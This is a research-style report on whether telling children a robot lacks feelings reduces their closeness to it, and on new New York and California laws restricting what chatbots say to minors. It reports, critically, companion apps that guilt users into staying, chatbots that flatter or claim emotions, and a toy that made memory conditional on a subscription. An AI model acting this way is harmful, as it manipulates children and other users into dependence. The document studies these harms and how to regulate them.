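Telling children that a robot has no feelings makes them see it as less human-like, but does not reliably make them feel less close to it. New York and California have restricted what chatbots may say to under-18s, including any claim to have emotions. Few of these rules are based on experiments with children, and those experiments measured closeness and trust, not over-attachment.

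### Does an expressive robot deceive a child?

A robot can look sad without being sad, and Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, count such displays as a way of deceiving children. They were writing about robots that companies were developing as carers, and asked what would happen if they replaced parents for part or all of the day. Their greatest concern was children's emotional wellbeing. A child who mistook the robot's displays for affection might come to rely on a carer that could not feel any.

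Turkle's objection does not depend on children being harmed. She values authenticity in relationships, and a machine that performs sympathy has never been ill or lost a friend.

Some philosophers reply that deception requires intent, and an engineer who gives a robot a smile may only want it to be pleasant. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, answer that people can come to believe something false without anyone intending it. They consider such deception wrong when it does harm.

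Children also enjoy pretence. They talk to dolls and shout warnings at puppets, and few adults consider this deception. Some scholars compare social robots with stage magic for this reason, as van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) note in *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities*. Others argue that a robot cannot help a child much without some bonding. Expressiveness can also help children learn, since those who heard the robot Tega's expressive voice were still using more of its phrases weeks later.

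However, the comparison with dolls has a weakness. Children in Severson's interviews said they were pretending about a stuffed dog, but many denied pretending about a robot dinosaur. And as Turkle pointed out, a child has to imagine a doll's demands, while the manufacturer writes a robot's.

Researchers also disagree about the harm. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson agrees with the Sharkeys on many points, but argues in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage* that exaggerating the danger helps nobody. In the most direct test, reported in *Ethical Implications of Artificial Expression of Emotion by Social Robots*, Van Maris (2021) studied older adults over time and concluded that emotional deception and attachment may have occurred but had little impact on them. This is only mildly reassuring, because young children may be easier to mislead.

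Both sides could accept that a robot's sadness is fake. They disagree about whether it misleads the child in a way that matters, which would require the display to create a false belief that leads to harm. In the Misty experiment, children aged 6 to 10 who heard the robot say it was scared were no more likely to think it could have feelings, which casts doubt on whether such displays create false beliefs. The teenagers on Reddit knew that their companions were artificial and felt guilt and grief anyway, so the harm may not depend on a false belief, and correcting one may not prevent over-attachment.

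False beliefs about privacy, such as trusting a chatbot's promise of secrecy, have clearer consequences. Researchers face this problem too. In *Deception, Secrets, Children, and Robots*, Kory Westlund and Breazeal (2015) describe two awkward situations from their own field: children telling secrets to a robot, and researchers misleading children about whether it acted by itself.

### Telling children that a robot has no feelings

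Van Straten and her colleagues tested the obvious remedy of telling children the truth about the robot. They randomly divided 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine into two equal groups. Each child spent about 12 minutes with a NAO robot, which chatted, acted out sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An assistant secretly controlled the robot, which said the same things to every child.

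An experimenter sat beside each child and interrupted 14 times. In one group, she told the children what the robot lacked. For example, when NAO asked about their favourite colour, she explained that robots have no favourite things, and later she told them, "Nao doesn't feel anything!" She also turned the robot round to show that it would keep talking with its back to them. In the other group, she talked about unrelated things such as fairy tales and football, using almost exactly the same number of words.

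The children then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Told what the robot lacks | Told unrelated facts | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can think, choose and have emotions | 1.60 | 3.53 | 3.0 |
| It is alive | 1.79 | 2.95 | 1.3 |
| It is like me | 1.89 | 2.74 | 1.2 |
| Talking to it felt like being with a person | 3.46 | 3.78 | 0.4 |
| Trust | 3.89 | 4.33 | 0.6 |
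| Closeness | 3.75 | 3.89 | 0.2 |

Every difference except the one in closeness was statistically significant. The first difference is so large partly because the informed children had just heard an adult say that NAO could not be happy or sad before being asked whether it could be happy and angry. The difference was much smaller on a more general question, which used a nine-point picture scale from human (1) to machine (9). Children who had heard the 14 explanations placed NAO at 6.00 on average, only slightly on the machine side of the middle, while the others placed it at 5.03.

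Van Straten and colleagues conclude that feelings of friendship do not depend on seeing a robot as human-like. That is plausible, since children of this age also feel close to pets and television characters. But their result leaves room for a moderate effect on closeness. The standard error of the gap in closeness is

√((0.82² + 0.63²) ÷ 72) ≈ 0.12

where 0.82 and 0.63 are the two groups' standard deviations. The true drop could therefore be anything up to about 0.14 + 1.96 × 0.12 ≈ 0.38 points, or half a standard deviation.

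*Transparent robots* (2023) reports a larger experiment, in which 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot that either described its own lack of human capacities or did not. Those who heard the description felt less close to the robot and trusted it less, and the analysis linked both effects to a weaker tendency to anthropomorphise it. But in another experiment, with 168 children aged 7 to 10, a robot's description of itself changed neither closeness nor trust. Showing those children the person who operated the robot made it seem less human-like and less independent, but did not make them feel less close to it.

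These results suggest that honesty has at most a small effect on closeness. Its effect on trust is less certain than the first experiment implies. Lower trust is also hard to interpret, because children may have doubted the robot's good intentions or felt that it had kept something from them that the experimenter then revealed.

Earlier attempts to explain robots to children had even less effect. In 2001 Turkle and her MIT colleagues introduced children to Kismet, a robotic head with a movable face, and Cog, which could copy their arm movements (Catholic World Report's *The “dark heart” of human-robot companionship*). Showing the children how the robots worked, and even letting them take control, did not weaken their sense of companionship. Van Straten and her team point out that these explanations were about machinery. Children can believe both that people built a robot and that it has a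 mind, so telling them it has no feelings may change their view more than telling them it has wires.

Nobody knows how long these effects last. In the study of 144 children, the researchers gave the questionnaire straight after the only session and later told both groups the truth, which ended the comparison. The Kühne-led study *How does children's anthropomorphism of a social robot develop over time?* found that children generally saw a robot as less human-like after repeated meetings. A disclosure on the first day might therefore only speed up a decline that would have happened anyway.

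The script would also need rewriting for current products. The experimenter told children that NAO could say only what was in its computer and could not react to their ideas, which would be false for a toy that runs on a language model. A child who heard this and then had a lively conversation with the toy might reasonably stop believing the adult.

### What children could lose

If an agent is useful because children feel close to it, a disclosure that reduces closeness also makes the agent less useful. For learning, the loss is probably small, because a character can give responsive replies, as Dora and Elinor did, without claiming to be the child's friend.

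Chatbots that children use for comfort are a harder case. Children with more anxiety or poorer family relationships tended to prefer the chatbot that claimed to care over the one that said it had no feelings. A lonely child might therefore stop using an honest chatbot, which would be a loss if the child had nobody else to turn to. An equally honest chatbot with a warmer tone might prevent this.

A notice saying "I am an AI" is also a weak protection against over-attachment, because it changes feelings of closeness so little. Parents and companies should not assume it is enough.

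### Other ways to design an agent

*AI Chatbots: Companionship & Minors* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, lists features associated with emotional harm, including flattery, human-like design, prolonging conversations and making them hard to stop. The commission found little evidence that any particular feature causes such harm in the population as a whole. Designers can still remove features that benefit the company more than the child, and several of these changes would be cheap.

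Designers can make a toy cheerful and curious without having it claim to be a child's friend. The most relevant evidence is again the comparison of the two chatbot conversations, which children read but did not take part in.

Designers could make a companion easy to leave by having it accept any ordinary goodbye and reply with a short one. The audit of adults' companion apps shows that some instead try to make users feel guilty for leaving. No experiment has tested whether a plain goodbye helps children leave, but it is hard to see how a child would benefit from being made to feel guilty.

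**Referral to an adult.** When a child says "I'm sad", a toy could respond kindly and suggest telling a parent or teacher. This addresses Goodacre's worry that children will confide in a toy and nobody else. The effect of the suggestion is unknown, and a child might find it dismissive. Researchers could test it with ordinary disappointments by giving some families a toy that makes the suggestion and others a toy that doesn't, then asking parents how often their child came to them with a problem.

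**Limits on memory.** There is better evidence that memory strengthens a relationship. In a study of 46 children aged 8 to 10, a robot that used its memory of each child kept them interested for longer over five sessions in two months, and they felt closer to it. Removing memory would probably weaken the bond, but it would also make a robot tutor worse, because it would have no record of which sums a child had found difficult.

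A company could plan for a robot's farewell by promising notice, a final conversation written with child psychologists, and software that lets the robot keep running, rather than making a sudden announcement like the one Moxie's owners received. Nobody has compared a gradual ending with a sudden one.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the broadest of the new state laws on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that a company may not provide to a user it knows to be under 18. Four concern suicide and other dangerous behaviour, sexual material, secrecy or isolation, and putting engagement ahead of safety. The other eight are mostly about posing as human and encouraging emotional dependence. They cover:

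- suggesting that the chatbot is human or alive, or has human emotions
- implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- presenting outputs as its own opinions or as emotional appeals
- flattery
- raising the user's emotions without a prompt
- using personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before
- deceiving minors about its mechanical nature
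- any other feature that simulates companionship and that the attorney general adds by regulation

The definition of a chatbot is also wide, covering any generative AI system that people can write or speak to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It excludes workplace systems, but it excludes tools for customer service, research or technical help only if they cannot discuss anything else.

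Gabbo's reply to the sad three-year-old, "I'm a happy little bot," would probably break the rule on emotions. A pirate captain in an adventure game might break it too, since the rule also covers fictional characters that seem human. Elinor's scripted replies would probably be allowed because no generative AI wrote them. The rule is less clear for a toy whose voice sighs or giggles, because those sounds could suggest an emotion even if the toy never mentions feelings.

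The memory rule could make chatbots slower to recognise that a child is in danger. If a 14-year-old mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and says on Tuesday that nothing matters any more, a chatbot might recognise the danger sooner by connecting the two conversations, but the law prohibits it from using Monday's information and makes no exception for safety.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, along with damages and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

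### California's two laws

California acted earlier and has already replaced part of its first law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. When a company knew that a user was a minor, the law required it to say that the chatbot was AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexually explicit content (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, deletes those three duties and introduces a much longer list. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies that admit children must take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from doing any of the following:

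- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- showing romantic interest
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
- asking for purchases as a condition of keeping the relationship going

The rule on purchases would apply to the toy in the Washington comic that wanted a subscription to remember a child's friends.

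Adam's Law also limits children to one hour of chatbot use at a stretch and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings. Push notifications and memory between conversations must be off by default. Unlike New York's law, Adam's Law lets a chatbot remember what it needs to keep a child safe. For users aged 16 and over, a company can switch memory on if it adds effective safeguards.

Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Large companies will need an independent audit from 2029, while those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

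The timing appears to leave a six-month gap in the protection of minors. The old duties towards them end when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacements do not start until 1 July. In between, companies must still have a protocol for suicidal users and must tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would mistake it for one. The break reminders and the specific protection against sexual content would lapse.

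### How well the evidence fits the rules

| Behaviour | New York | California | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming emotions | Bans even suggesting them | Bans claims | At ages 7 to 10, disclosure makes a robot seem less human-like, with mixed effects on closeness |
| Claiming a relationship | Bans it | Bans romance and claims of a special bond | 11- to 15-year-olds found caring language closer, but only read it |
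| Flattery | Bans it | Bans excessive praise | No experiment on children's attachment |
| Personal memory | Bans most use after 12 hours | Off by default | Children aged 8 to 10 felt closer to a robot that remembered them |
| Resisting a goodbye | Probably bans pleading as an emotional appeal | Bans discouraging breaks | An audit with adults and tests of toys |
| Long sessions | No limit | One hour at a time, two a day | Heavier adult users were lonelier, but the cause is unclear |

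Two studies of children give some support to the rules on memory and caring language, although both measured closeness rather than over-attachment. California's time limits have less support. No trial shows that two hours is safer than three, and the kind of use may matter more than the number of hours. The limits may still help some teenagers who cannot stop.

State senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored New York's bill, developed it with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* describes the research they used as the most current. Common Sense Media also produced some of the best-known surveys and product tests, and later praised the law as the strongest in the country. This involvement doesn't make its figures wrong, but independent researchers should evaluate the law's effects.

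The Virginia commission accepts that the scientific evidence is limited but still recommends legislation. It argues that governments waited too long to regulate social media, partly because the companies held the data that would have shown what was happening. This is a good argument for California's audits and published safety policies, which could produce better evidence, but a weaker one for permanently banning a particular kind of sentence. The commission also suggests reviewing any law's effects after it passes, which would suit both states.

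### The federal government and the eight-state lawsuit

Congress has not passed a comparable law, but states have passed their own. The Virginia commission counted 16 states with chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. LaCasse counted 12 in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, presumably using a narrower definition. A White House executive order discourages states from regulating AI heavily but exempts child safety, which helps explain why so many of these laws concern minors.

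The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a new law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they measured the effects of companion chatbots on children. Such orders gather information and do not accuse a company of wrongdoing.

Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT broke state consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Unlike the families' lawsuits, a consumer protection case usually depends on whether the company's conduct was unfair or misleading, so the states may be able to win without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death.

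### Rules for talking toys

Neither state law mentions toys, but both seem to cover many of them. New York's definition includes systems that people talk to, and California's depends on whether a chatbot can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, so both apply whether or not the system is inside a plush toy. Federal privacy law also requires a parent's consent before an online service, including a connected toy, collects personal information from a child under 13. That law covers recordings of what a child says, but it doesn't regulate whether the toy claims to love the child.

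The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, in ways likely to cause significant harm. This would apply to the worst manipulation, but the harm from a toy that tells a child it will miss them might fall well short of significant. A new EU toy safety regulation specifically requires manufacturers to consider the risks of digital toys to children's mental health, but it does not apply until August 2030.

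The UK's Children's Code sets standards for how online services use children's data and has a section on connected toys. Like the American privacy law, it deals more with information than with relationships. Partly in response to this gap, Goodacre and Gibson call for safety standards for AI toys.

### The objections

Technology companies complain mainly that New York's law is vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a maths tutor says "Well done, that was a hard one", that might be flattery or accurate feedback. California's wording, which prohibits praise out of proportion to the context, is easier to apply.

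The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of New York's law would cover tutoring, language-learning and accessibility tools. Legislators later changed the text, but the final definition is still broad enough to include many of these tools. Tech:NYC, an industry group, warns that young people could lose homework help, according to The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026). Under the law, a company can remove the unsafe features and keep offering a tutor to minors, but a cautious company might find it cheaper to exclude everyone under 18.

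A trade association for computer and internet companies proposes protecting only children under 13, arguing that the higher limit would restrict teenagers' access to information (Sepe, 2026, *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*). Teenagers have a stronger claim to privacy and independence than younger children, but the lower limit would leave out the group with the most evidence of serious trouble. The posts about being unable to stop came from 13- to 17-year-olds, and the young people in the best-known lawsuits were 14 to 17.

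Any age limit also requires companies to check the age of every user, including adults. New York does not let a company accept a user's own claim to be an adult. The company must offer more than one way to check age, including one that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and must delete the information immediately afterwards. California relies mainly on an age bracket that a phone's operating system passes to each app, so users do not have to prove their age to every company.

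Mistakes could affect many people. Suppose that a service has 21 million users, of whom 2.1 million are minors, roughly the figures for Character.AI's American accounts. If its software judged age correctly for 95% of each group, it would miss 105,000 minors and wrongly class

18,900,000 × 0.05 = 945,000

adults as children. Those adults would make up almost a third of everyone classed as a minor, and would have to show more evidence or accept the restricted version.

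The loss of support matters most for a child who has nobody else. Neither law stops a chatbot from responding kindly to a child who says they are lonely, but New York's rule against bringing up the user's emotions makes it risky for the chatbot to ask the same child the next day how they feel. New York's law also has no transition period, so teenagers there who depend on a companion could find on 1 January that it no longer remembers their troubles or calls itself their friend. Companies could ease the change by explaining it beforehand and directing users to human support, but the law does not require this.

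American courts may decide which laws on over-attachment stand, because the Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not shown that the games caused harm. A company could likewise argue that the government has not shown harm from a chatbot that calls itself a friend. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, and in 2025 the judge in the Setzer case declined to rule at an early stage that it was. Rules about time limits, notifications and memory may be easier to defend, because they restrict how a product works rather than what it says.
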